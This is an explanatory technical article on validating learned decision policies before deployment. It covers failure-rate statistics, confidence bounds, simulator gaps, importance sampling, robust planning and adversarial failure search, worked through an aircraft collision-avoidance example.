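# Validating a learned decision policy before deployment: failure rates, rare-event simulation, robustness and adversarial search

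## How a policy's failure rate is defined and measured

Policy validation means estimating how a decision-making system will fail, and how often, before it goes into use. A policy is a rule that picks an action from what the system observes at each step. Engineers can write this rule by hand, but in many systems they train a neural network by adjusting its weights until its actions score well. Aircraft collision-avoidance logic, driving systems, robot controllers and language-model agents can all run on learned policies. Engineers can tell little from the weights about what a policy will do in an untried situation, and waiting for crashes in service is unacceptable. Testers therefore run the policy many times in simulation and look for failures.

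*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews the main validation methods. *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026) is a textbook on the same subject. According to its distributor, Penguin Random House, it first puts validation problems into a common form, then covers methods that sample runs of the system, followed by formal methods, explainability and monitoring during use.

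### Trajectories and the nominal model

To simulate a policy, a tester needs a model of everything the policy does not control. At each step the world is in some state s, which for a driving system might hold the position and speed of every vehicle nearby. The policy picks an action a. A transition model T then gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action, and an initial distribution b gives the probability of each starting state. One complete run, from start to end, is a trajectory, written τ. A rollout is one simulated run, and it yields one trajectory. For a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, the probability of a trajectory is a product:

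P(τ) = b(s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · T(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

If the policy itself picks actions at random, each step contributes one more factor, the probability of the action it took.

Corso and colleagues describe the same process but separate out the randomness. A disturbance is one random input, such as another car's swerve or a sensor error, and a full sequence of disturbances determines the trajectory. The nominal model is the probability model that generates the disturbances, which can be traffic, wind, sensor noise or user requests. Engineers build it from recorded data or expert judgement, and every simulated failure rate is defined relative to such a model.

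*Policy Validation*, a chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), defines the performance of a policy π as an expectation over trajectories:

F(π) = E[f(τ)] = Σ P(τ) f(τ)

The function f assigns a number to each trajectory, such as the fuel used or the smallest distance to another aircraft. If f is 1 for trajectories that meet the stated definition of failure and 0 for all others, its expectation is the sum of the probabilities of the failing trajectories. This sum is the probability that a run fails, called the failure probability, p.

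The definition of failure has to be exact enough for a program to check. Corso and colleagues give the example of a near mid-air collision, which occurs if two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The length of a run also matters, because a failure probability per encounter differs from one per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense for flight control than a rate per hour.

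An average does not show the shape of a distribution, and *Policy Validation* also lists the variance, the fifth percentile, and the mean of the values below the fifth percentile. These are useful for graded metrics such as miss distance, where two policies can have the same average but very different worst outcomes. They add little when the metric is only 0 or 1. If a policy fails in fewer than 5 per cent of runs, the mean over its worst 5 per cent is the failure rate divided by 0.05.

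### What a validator can ask

Falsification is a search for any trajectory in which the policy fails, however improbable. It needs a simulator and a definition of failure, but no nominal model. Finding one such trajectory shows that the policy can fail, but an unsuccessful search is much less conclusive. In its account of these methods, the Stanford AI Lab says more research is needed on how confident we can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

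A falsifying trajectory may be too unlikely to matter in practice, such as one in which six cars swerve at once. Engineers therefore use most-likely-failure analysis to look for the falsifying trajectory with the highest probability, or probability density, under the nominal model. They can then replay that trajectory and judge whether the failure deserves a fix.

Failure probability estimation estimates p, the total probability of all failing trajectories. The probability of the most likely failure is a poor estimate of p. Suppose the most likely failing trajectory has probability 10⁻⁸, and 10,000 others have probability 10⁻⁹ each. The total is about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the probability of the most likely one. A policy with one relatively likely failure can therefore have a lower total failure probability than a policy with many less likely ones.

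All of these answers depend on the simulator, and the two that involve probabilities also depend on the nominal model. In robustness analysis, the tester changes the model, for example by making the brakes weaker or the sensors noisier, and checks how much the answers change.

Most work on learned policies treats the policy as a black box. The tester supplies inputs and observes what happens, without reasoning about the internals. White-box methods use the internals and can sometimes prove that no failure exists. Corso and colleagues note that such proofs are feasible for small neural networks but generally not for networks with millions or billions of parameters. Black-box testing also works when a company will not disclose its design, but it provides statistical evidence rather than proof.

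### Counting failures

The simplest statistic is the Monte Carlo estimate. Draw n independent rollouts from the nominal model, count the failures k, and take the share:

p̂ = k / n

Each rollout fails independently with probability p, so its outcome, scored 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n outcomes divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the estimated failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/n).

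For rare failures this number looks reassuringly small even when the estimate is useless. A standard error of 0.00001 is excellent if p is 0.1 and hopeless if p is 0.000001. The relative error, which is the standard error divided by the estimate, is the better guide. Dividing by p gives

r = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

When the failure probability p is small, the relative error of its estimate is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures seen, since np is the expected number of failures in n simulations. *Policy Validation* has an exercise in which a million simulations of a collision-avoidance system produce 10 collisions. The estimate is 10⁻⁵, and its relative error is 0.316, or 1/√10, because only 10 collisions were seen.

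Solving for n gives the cost of a given precision:

n ≈ 1/(p r²)

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10 per cent takes 10⁶ × 100 = 10⁸ rollouts. At one second per rollout on a single processor, this takes a little over three years. For language models, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives a corresponding figure of about 10¹¹ rollouts for an output with probability 10⁻⁹. A larger network or more cars in the scene makes each rollout slower but does not change the number needed. Importance sampling can reduce that number by drawing rollouts from a distribution where failures are more common and then reweighting them.

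### When no run fails

A good policy may complete every test without a failure. The estimate is then zero, and so is its estimated standard error, as if the tester knew p perfectly. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, note that the standard confidence formula breaks down at this point. A direct argument works better. If the failure probability is p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Find the p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

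(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes n test runs without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand runs without a failure give a bound of 0.3 per cent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for n above 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

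The bound means only that if the policy's failure probability were above 3/n, n runs without a failure would have been less than 5 per cent likely. It does not show that the policy is safe. A policy that fails on average once in 1,000 runs still has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without failing.

If some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound extends the same reasoning. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying black-box policies, takes the upper bound on the failure rate from a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, where k is the number of failures in n runs. With one failure, the 95 per cent bound is about 4.7/n. *CORE-RL* accepts a policy only if the bound is below a threshold set in advance. For a threshold of 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, 45 runs without a failure are enough.

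The number of test runs needed depends heavily on the choice of bound. Corso and colleagues illustrate the zero-failure case with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that ignores the low variance of rare events. Ruling out a failure probability above one in a thousand at 95 per cent confidence takes about 1.8 million failure-free runs with this bound, but only about 3,000 with the exact calculation.

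Three million runs without a failure support the claim that a policy's failure probability p is below one in a million. Measuring a p of that size to 10 per cent would take a hundred million runs. A policy whose p is exactly one in a million has only a 5 per cent chance of completing three million runs without a failure. To have a 75 per cent chance, its p must be about one in ten million.

The most demanding requirements would take too long to verify through failure-free testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite a civil aviation requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Using a Bayesian calculation that assumes no prior knowledge, they find that a system that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. Establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free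 testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. Strong prior evidence could shorten the testing, but they doubt that software developers usually have any.

The rule of three also rests on assumptions that are easy to break.

- **Independent runs.** A thousand rollouts that share one traffic recording may amount to far fewer. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, reports having treated 3,200 overlapping trajectories as independent when they came from only four.
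- **One fixed policy.** The developer has to choose the policy before the test. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates, each with a true failure probability of 3/n, and keeps any that finishes cleanly. The chance that at least one does is 64 per cent, not 5. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, show that choosing among candidates requires a correction. The simplest is to divide the 5 per cent by 20, which raises the bound from 3/n to about 6/n.
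- **A correct nominal model.** Vincent and colleagues state this as a requirement that the simulator exactly represent the dynamics the robot will meet.

The model used for testing never quite matches the world in which the policy will run. More rollouts give a more precise estimate of p, the failure probability in simulation, but they don't reduce this mismatch, which is called the simulator gap. If the simulator misstates the failure probability by up to ε, the real probability can be as high as p + ε. When p is one in a million and ε is one in ten thousand, that upper limit is about 100 times p.

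### What learning adds

All of this also applies to hand-written software. Learning makes the gap between simulated and real performance worse, because training selects for any behaviour that scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong.

Part of the problem is selection. An optimiser compares many candidate policies by their simulated scores. Each score is a true value plus an error, and picking the highest favours candidates whose errors happen to be flattering. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. If Ĵ(θ) is the average score of the policy with parameters θ over a random sample of simulator settings, then

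E[max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max E[Ĵ(θ)]

When the highest-scoring policy is chosen from several candidates, its score is too high on average, even if each candidate's score is unbiased. Scoring the chosen policy again on fresh rollouts with new random settings removes this bias from the final estimate, but not errors built into the simulator, which recur in every rollout.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) deals with those built-in errors. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. It proves that, when all policies whose rule may change over time are considered, any imperfect model is exploitable unless it orders every policy correctly or gives them all the same value. The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but not how much harm the wrong choice does or whether training will find it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective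 Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a reason to expect trouble: developers usually fit learned simulators for average accuracy, but the result of training depends on the worst error the policy can exploit.

In an audit, Singh rebuilt a published neural-network simulator of a four-legged robot and trained walking policies inside it. At most one of 512 simulated runs (0.2 per cent) ended in a fall. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for that record is about 0.9 per cent, which is statistically sound but applies only to the simulator. In a separate physics model, the same policies fell in all 80 runs. The recorded motion used to train the simulator, 10,000 rows in all, contained no falls, so the network could not learn to simulate them. The physics model was Singh's own and he ran no hardware tests, so the true failure rate on a robot is unknown.

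A tester should not judge a policy only in the simulator used to train it. *Policy Validation* recommends optimising the policy with a fairly simple model and evaluating it with a model as complex as the tester can justify. The second model also has errors, but the policy has not adapted to them during training.

Learning also complicates repair. Retraining a policy to fix a failure found in testing can change the network's behaviour everywhere, including in situations it used to handle well. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that a fix to ordinary software can likewise introduce a new fault, and that the possible harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. After retraining, the number of failure-free runs, n in the rule of three, therefore restarts at zero. The new runs also need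 new disturbances, since the developer has already trained the policy against the old ones. If a policy keeps learning after deployment, the version in use soon differs from the one that passed the test.

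## A small aircraft encounter worked through with each method

The textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*, by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, uses one small problem for nearly every method in its chapter on validation. Two aircraft approach each other head-on, and a policy tells one of them when to climb or descend. Four numbers describe the whole situation, so a computer can calculate the collision probability almost directly. That answer provides a check on the sampling methods that is rarely available for a large system.

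### The encounter and the two policies

The state consists of the aircraft's altitude relative to the intruder (h), its vertical rate (ḣ), the previous advisory, and the time left until the aircraft meet (t). Every second the policy chooses between no advisory, a climb at 5 m/s and a descent at 5 m/s. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, the problem's online documentation, gives the dynamics. After an advisory, the aircraft moves towards the advised vertical rate with an acceleration ḧ of at most 1 m/s². A random disturbance v adds −2, 0 or +2 m/s², with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. With a time step of one second, the updates are:

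h ← h + ḣ
ḣ ← ḣ + ḧ + v
t ← t − 1

A collision occurs if the aircraft are within 50 m of each other vertically when t reaches zero. Without disturbances, an aircraft that starts at the intruder's altitude climbs 12.5 m in the 5 seconds it needs to reach 5 m/s, then takes another 7.5 seconds to climb the remaining 37.5 m. In this case, an advisory that comes less than about 12.5 seconds before the aircraft meet is too late to prevent a collision.

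Each run begins 40 seconds before the meeting, with h uniform between −200 and 200 m and ḣ uniform between −10 and 10 m/s. The printed chapter swaps these two ranges, apparently by mistake. Its plot of starting states shows altitudes up to 200 m and rates up to 10 m/s, and an aircraft climbing at 200 m/s would rise 8 km in 40 seconds, far more than the miss distances the chapter reports.

The first policy comes from optimisation. A collision costs 1 and each change of advisory costs 0.01. Dynamic programming then finds the best action in every state by working backwards from t = 0, where the outcome is known:

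U(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) U(s′) ]

Here R is the reward (minus the penalties), T is the transition model, and U(s) is the highest expected total reward from state s. Altitude and vertical rate are continuous, so the computer solves the equation on a grid of states and interpolates between them.

The second policy is a hand-written rule. If the two aircraft are within 50 m vertically and less than 30 seconds from meeting, it advises a climb when the aircraft is above the intruder and a descent otherwise. The rule ignores the vertical rate. An aircraft that is 150 m below the intruder with 30 seconds left, climbing at 5 m/s, is heading straight for it, but the rule issues no advisory until the gap is under 50 m, about 21 seconds later. With nine seconds left, the aircraft cannot reverse its climb in time. An immediate descent would have left more than 200 m between them.

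Dynamic programming can also evaluate a policy. The computer fixes the policy's action in each state and counts 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. The result is c(s), the probability of a collision from each state. Weighting these values by the initial distribution b gives the overall failure probability:

p = Σ b(s) c(s)

*Policy Validation* plots c(s) for both policies. The optimised policy is quite safe if it has more than 20 seconds to act. The simple rule is much riskier, partly because it ignores the vertical rate.

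This problem is much simpler than a real encounter because the policy knows the state exactly and the intruder never manoeuvres. JuliaCon's *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), a conference talk on the successor textbook, uses a similar encounter in which observation errors cause the controller to make bad decisions.

### Three collisions in 10,000 rollouts

In 10,000 rollouts, the optimised policy had three collisions. The Monte Carlo estimate of the collision probability is therefore 3 × 10⁻⁴, with a standard error of 1.73 × 10⁻⁴ and a relative error of 0.578, close to 1/√3. The estimate jumps at each collision and then falls until the next. The estimate for advisory frequency settles much sooner because advisories are far more common than collisions.

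The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from −0.39 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.39 × 10⁻⁴, which includes impossible negative probabilities. The formula relies on a normal approximation to the distribution of the estimate, which is poor with so few collisions.

The exact interval is the two-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson bound. Its upper end is the 97.5 per cent quantile of the beta distribution used for that bound. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, give the lower end for k collisions in n runs as the 2.5 per cent quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. If p equalled this lower end, the probability of three or more collisions would be 2.5 per cent. The table adds the Wilson interval, which also uses a normal approximation but calculates the variance from the candidate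 value of p rather than from the estimate.

| 95 per cent interval for 3 collisions in 10,000 runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.39 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Wilson | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.62 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

The negative lower end does little harm, since a tester can easily spot it and replace it with zero. The upper end matters more for safety, and the normal formula puts it too low. If the true probability were exactly 3 × 10⁻⁴, about 20 per cent of such experiments would produce a normal interval that misses it, nearly always because there was no collision or only one. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, recommend the exact interval when the stated confidence level has to hold, because its coverage never falls below that level, though it is somewhat wider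 than necessary. The Wilson interval's coverage is usually close to the stated level but can fall below it.

The upper end of the exact interval is still 14 times the lower end. McGrath and Burke suggest choosing the number of runs so that the margin of error is between 10 and 50 per cent of the probability itself. For a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴, their formula gives about 51,000 runs for a 50 per cent margin and 1.3 million for a 10 per cent margin.

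### Trading collisions against advisories

A policy could avoid more collisions by issuing more advisories, but frequent changes of advisory are a burden, and the penalties set the balance between the two. With a penalty of 1 for a collision and 0.01 for a change, an extra change is worthwhile only if it lowers the collision probability by more than one percentage point. A designer may well find that too lax about collisions, and can use a trade analysis to see how stricter penalties would affect the number of advisory changes.

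*Policy Validation* sets the penalty for a collision to θ and the penalty for an advisory change to 1 − θ, then optimises a new policy for each value of θ. The original penalties correspond to a θ of about 0.99. Plotting each policy's collision probability against its expected number of advisory changes gives a trade-off curve. As θ approaches 1, collisions become very rare and advisory changes more frequent. As θ approaches 0, the policy stops issuing advisories. Both metrics are sums over the steps of a run, so dynamic programming can compute them without sampling.

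The chapter plots two more curves for the simple rule, one by varying its altitude threshold and one by varying its time threshold. For any given level of safety, some value of θ gives an optimised policy that achieves it with fewer expected advisory changes than the simple rule on either curve.

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy under consideration dominates it, and the Pareto optimal policies form the Pareto frontier. An exercise in the chapter scores four policies on three metrics, where higher is better. The policy that scores 5.3, 6.0 and 2.8 dominates the one that scores 2.7, 1.1 and 2.8, even though they tie on the third metric. The other two policies each have the highest score on some metric, so no policy dominates them.

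Pareto optimality depends on which policies the designer has tried, because adding a better policy can push an old one off the frontier. Pareto optimality also does not determine how many advisory changes one avoided collision is worth. If the collision probabilities come from sampling, a policy with three collisions in 10,000 runs is not clearly safer than one with five.

### Importance sampling

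Direct sampling spends most of its runs on encounters that were never dangerous. Importance sampling draws them from a proposal distribution Q instead. With f(τ) again equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, multiplying and dividing each term of the failure probability by Q(τ) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ f(τ) P(τ) = Σ f(τ) [P(τ) / Q(τ)] Q(τ)

The right-hand side is an average over trajectories drawn from Q. A tester can therefore draw n trajectories from Q and compute

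p̂ = (1/n) Σ f(τᵢ) w(τᵢ), where w(τ) = P(τ) / Q(τ)

The ratio w is the importance weight. If a failing trajectory is ten times as likely under the proposal as under the nominal model, it counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals p on average.

The derivation requires only that Q be positive wherever f(τ)P(τ) is not zero (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*). A proposal for estimating collisions may therefore leave out trajectories that never collide. If it leaves out some that do collide, the estimate converges to the probability of the remaining collisions, which is too low, and the error is not visible in the results. *Policy Validation* gives a stricter rule, safe for any metric, that Q should cover every trajectory possible under the nominal model.

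Some proposals are much better than others. The optimal one is proportional to |f(τ)|P(τ). For a failure probability, this becomes

Q*(τ) = f(τ) P(τ) / p

Q* is the nominal model restricted to failures. Every trajectory drawn from it fails, and every weight P(τ)/Q*(τ) equals the failure probability p. A single run would give the exact answer, but the tester would need to know p already to calculate the weight, and would also need to know in advance which trajectories fail.

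Another exercise in the chapter shows this in a simple case. A number x is uniform between 0 and 5, and the metric is −1 if x is at most 1 and 0 otherwise. The optimal proposal is uniform between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.3 has density 0.2 under the nominal model and 1 under the proposal, so its weight is 0.2 and the estimate is −0.2. Every draw from this proposal gives the same estimate, which is the exact expected value of the metric.

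In the aircraft example, *Policy Validation* approximates the optimal proposal by changing only the starting states. It makes the problem harder by starting each run 20 seconds before the aircraft meet instead of 40. Dynamic programming on a grid gives c(s), the collision probability from each starting state, and the proposal draws starts in proportion to c(s). Each run then follows the nominal model, so the transition probabilities cancel in the weight. Since the nominal starts are uniform, the weight is p/c(s), as long as the grid values are accurate. A start with ten times the average collision probability gets a weight of one tenth.

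In about 50,000 rollouts with each method, importance sampling with this proposal produced 939 collisions and direct sampling produced 246. Both methods gave the same estimate of roughly 0.5 per cent, but importance sampling was close to it after 10,000 rollouts. The grid calculation used to build the proposal had in effect already estimated the answer, but in a larger problem a tester would have only a rough idea of which starts are dangerous.

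The proposal could also bias the disturbances, which would produce still more collisions. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) does this with a proposal that depends on the state at each step.

### Uneven weights

The number of collisions can overstate how much a proposal improves the estimate. Suppose that 1 per cent of starts lead to a collision 40 per cent of the time, and the other 99 per cent lead to one 0.1 per cent of the time. The overall probability is again about 0.5 per cent. Direct sampling would produce about 250 collisions in 50,000 runs and a relative error of 6.3 per cent. A proposal that draws starts in proportion to their collision probability would produce about 16,000 collisions, but the relative error would still be 6.3 per cent.

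This is because a fifth of the failure probability comes from the safer starts, which the proposal now samples much less often. It would produce only about ten collisions from them, each with a weight of about 5, and chance variation in those ten would outweigh the precision gained from the other 16,000.

The effective sample size measures this effect. For weights w₁, w₂ and so on, it is

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

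nₑ equals the number of runs if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. For a rare failure, nₑ is most informative when calculated from the failing runs alone, because the relative error is then about 1/√nₑ. In the example, the 16,000 collisions have an effective sample size of 250, the same as direct sampling. In the textbook's experiment, nₑ cannot exceed the 939 collisions, so the relative error was at best about 3.3 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for direct sampling.

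The lowest-variance proposal that changes only the start draws starts in proportion to b(s)√c(s). It puts less extra weight on dangerous starts than the textbook's proposal does. In the example, it would cut the variance by a factor of about 3.6.

If the proposal biases the disturbances at every step, the weights become more uneven as runs get longer, because each run's weight is a product with one factor per second. Suppose the proposal raises the probability of an upward disturbance from 0.25 to 0.35 and lowers that of a downward one from 0.25 to 0.15. The effective sample size over all runs is then about 16 per cent of the number of runs after 20 seconds, and under 3 per cent after 40 seconds.

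Owen estimates how often a project of ten tasks with random durations takes more than 70 days. He first made every task four times as long on average. In 10,000 simulated projects, the effective sample size was 4.9, and one project carried 43 per cent of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing time and ran 200,000 simulations. The estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of about 1 per cent, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with direct sampling. Yet the effective sample size over all runs was only 7,470. A low effective sample size over all runs is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not by itself show that the failure estimate is bad.

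Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed a simple protection against very large weights. A fraction λ of the runs come from the nominal model, and the rest come from the chosen proposal Q₀:

Q(τ) = λ P(τ) + (1 − λ) Q₀(τ)

Q(τ) is at least λP(τ), so the weight P(τ)/Q(τ) is at most 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, no run can have a weight above 10. The mixture also gives some probability to every trajectory that the nominal model allows, so it always meets the coverage condition. In the example with two kinds of start, a mixture with λ = 0.5 lowers the weight of a safer-start collision from 5 to about 1.7, and the relative error falls from 6.3 to 3.7 per cent.

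The protection reduces precision somewhat when the original proposal is already good. Hesterberg tested it by estimating the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, which is 1 per cent. A well-chosen proposal alone reduced the mean squared error by a factor of about 36 compared with direct sampling. With λ = 0.1 the factor was 33, and with λ = 0.5 it was 19. He generally uses values between 0.1 and 0.5, with higher values for harder problems.

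A mixture also helps when the tester wants to estimate several quantities from the same runs. A proposal designed to cause collisions can give a very poor estimate of how often the policy issues advisories. In Hesterberg's test, the proposal that worked well for the rare event did about 18,000 times worse than direct sampling at estimating the probability that the event would not occur.

Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 can make estimates of rare events worse. Hesterberg found that with the unmixed proposal, rescaling turned the 36-fold improvement into an error larger than that of direct sampling. Rescaling makes the estimate depend on the erratic weights of runs without a failure, which otherwise have no effect on it.

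The cap on the weights does not ensure that the runs find every kind of failure. If they miss a region of failures entirely, the effective sample size will not show it. Such misses are especially likely when the proposal was learned from earlier failures.

### Varying the acceleration limit

All these estimates assume that the aircraft can accelerate vertically at up to 1 m/s². The true limit is lower if the aircraft is heavier than assumed or its pilot responds more gently. *Policy Validation* keeps the optimised policy fixed and evaluates it in simulators with limits between 0 and 2 m/s². The results vary so widely that they are plotted on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹. With a limit of 0.25 m/s², the policy performs poorly from some states because the aircraft takes longer to reach the advised vertical rate. With a limit of 1.25 m/s², it is only slightly safer than with 1 m/s².

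This asymmetry comes from the way climb time depends on the acceleration limit. Without disturbances, an aircraft with acceleration limit a needs about 10 + 2.5/a seconds to climb 50 m from level flight, for limits of 0.25 m/s² or more. It needs 12.5 seconds at the planned limit, 12 seconds at 1.25 m/s² and 20 seconds at 0.25 m/s². Even unlimited acceleration would save only 2.5 seconds, because the advised climb rate is still 5 m/s. Overestimating the limit is therefore much more dangerous than underestimating it by the same amount. The policy times its advisories for an aircraft that needs 12.5 seconds, and by then an aircraft that accelerates more slowly may be unable to escape.

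Importance weights can reduce the computation needed for some sweeps. To find out what happens if nonzero disturbances are more common, a tester can reuse the old trajectories, weighting each by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. If upward and downward disturbances each have probability 0.3 instead of 0.25, the effective sample size over 40 seconds is still about 21 per cent of the number of runs.

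This does not work for the acceleration limit. When an aircraft starts to climb from level flight with a limit of 1 m/s², its vertical rate changes by −1, 1 or 3 m/s in the first second, depending on the disturbance. With a limit of 0.25 m/s², it changes by −1.75, 0.25 or 2.25 m/s. The old simulator could not have produced the new trajectories, so the tester has to run the policy again.

A sweep shows how much the failure probability depends on one assumption. It does not show how likely each value is, and it covers only the errors the tester thought to vary. General bounds on model error can cover more, but they need some limit on the total mismatch between simulator and reality.

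### Planning for several models

If a policy turns out to be too sensitive, the designer can plan for several models from the start. Robust dynamic programming replaces the single transition model with a set T₁, …, Tₘ, each with its own reward function. The update becomes

Uₖ₊₁(s) = max over a, min over i, of [ Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ Tᵢ(s′ | s, a) Uₖ(s′) ]

The factor γ discounts later rewards and can be 1 in a short encounter like this one. For each action, the computer finds the model that gives the worst outcome, then picks the action whose worst outcome is best.

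Suppose that in some state, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.004 if the acceleration limit is 1 m/s² and 0.080 if it is 0.25 m/s². An immediate advisory has expected penalties of 0.012 and 0.030 for the same two limits. A planner that assumes 1 m/s² will wait. The robust planner compares the worst cases, 0.080 and 0.030, and issues the advisory. If the limit is 1 m/s², the advisory raises the expected penalty by 0.008. Over many encounters, the pilot receives more unnecessary advisories, and the designer has to judge whether protection in the case of the lower acceleration limit justifies them.

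The theory comes from Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002, published in a journal in 2005). Iyengar builds the set of models from statistical confidence regions, so a designer with recorded data can choose the confidence level. For these sets, the robust calculation takes only modestly more computation than the ordinary one.

The update assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst model can be chosen independently for each state and action. For the aircraft, this lets the acceleration limit change every second. A real aircraft's limit may be unknown, but it will stay roughly the same throughout the encounter. The robust calculation can combine a slow response to one advisory with a fast response to the next, and produce a worse result than any single model in the set would give. Iyengar acknowledges that the assumption is not always appropriate.

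Dropping the rectangularity assumption makes the problem much harder. Ordinary robust planning repeats an update that brings any two estimates of U closer together, so it is guaranteed to converge. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that no such update exists for non-rectangular sets of models.

An intermediate assumption lets the models for different actions in the same state depend on each other but keeps different states independent. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) points out that the best policy may then have to choose its actions at random. Random advisories would be hard to justify to a pilot. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains robust planning as a game between the policy and an opponent who picks the model. Under Iyengar's assumption,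 the opponent effectively moves after seeing the action, so randomness doesn't help the policy. Under the intermediate assumption, both move at once, and an unpredictable policy can do better, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### The adversary's decision problem

Adversarial analysis tests a fixed policy against an imagined adversary, whereas robust planning uses such an adversary to design the policy. At each step, the policy picks its action, and the adversary then picks the next state from those the transition model allows. In the aircraft problem, this means choosing the disturbance.

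The adversary wants the policy to do badly, but a very improbable disaster is of little interest. *Policy Validation* therefore gives it two goals, with a constant η ≥ 0 to set the balance between them (the chapter calls it λ). If π(s) is the policy's action in state s and the adversary picks s′ as the next state, the adversary's reward is

R′(s, s′) = −R(s, π(s)) + η log T(s′ | s, π(s))

The probability of a trajectory from a given start is a product of transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Adding up the adversary's rewards over a run gives

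(−1) × (the policy's total reward) + η × log(probability of the trajectory)

This turns validation into an ordinary decision problem whose states are the original states and whose actions are the possible next states. The problem is deterministic because the adversary always gets the state it picks. Dynamic programming, which produced the policy, can also solve this problem, as can a shortest-path algorithm.

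In the aircraft problem, a zero disturbance has probability 0.5 and each of the other two has probability 0.25. Compared with a zero disturbance, each nonzero disturbance halves the probability of the trajectory and reduces the adversary's reward by η log 2, or about 0.69η. A collision adds 1 to the reward. If η is 0.1, the adversary will use up to 14 nonzero disturbances to cause a collision. If η is 0, it will use any number, because the probability of the trajectory does not affect its reward. If η is below about 0.014, it can increase its reward by using a nonzero disturbance just to cause one more change of advisory, since each change also counts against the policy.

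To search for the most likely failure, the chapter removes the policy's own rewards and defines

- R′ = log T(s′ | s, π(s)) at every step before the run ends
- R′ = 0 if the run ends in a failure
- R′ = −∞ if the run ends without a failure

Any run without a failure now has a total of minus infinity, and a failing run's total is the logarithm of its probability. The adversary's best run is therefore the most likely failure from the given start. For the aircraft, this is the collision that needs the fewest nonzero disturbances.

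The infinite penalty is the same for every harmless run, however close it came to a collision, so it can't guide a search toward collisions. Dynamic programming doesn't need that guidance because it covers every state on the grid. Methods that try a limited number of runs, such as tree search, work better with a penalty that grows with the miss distance.

If the most likely failure looks extremely implausible on replay, engineers can have more confidence in the policy. But a failure's low probability alone doesn't show that it is implausible. Even a run with no disturbance for 20 seconds has a probability of only 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and a typical run, with about ten nonzero disturbances, is a thousand times less likely than that. The total collision probability from 20 seconds away is about 0.5 per cent, so an average start must have more than 5,000 sequences of disturbances that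 end in a collision.

Engineers should look at the pattern of disturbances rather than the probability of the exact sequence. Ten disturbances are far less likely to all push the aircraft towards the intruder than to push it in mixed directions, although any single mixed sequence is just as unlikely as the one where all ten push towards the intruder. If a collision needs only two or three badly timed disturbances, the policy probably has a real weakness.

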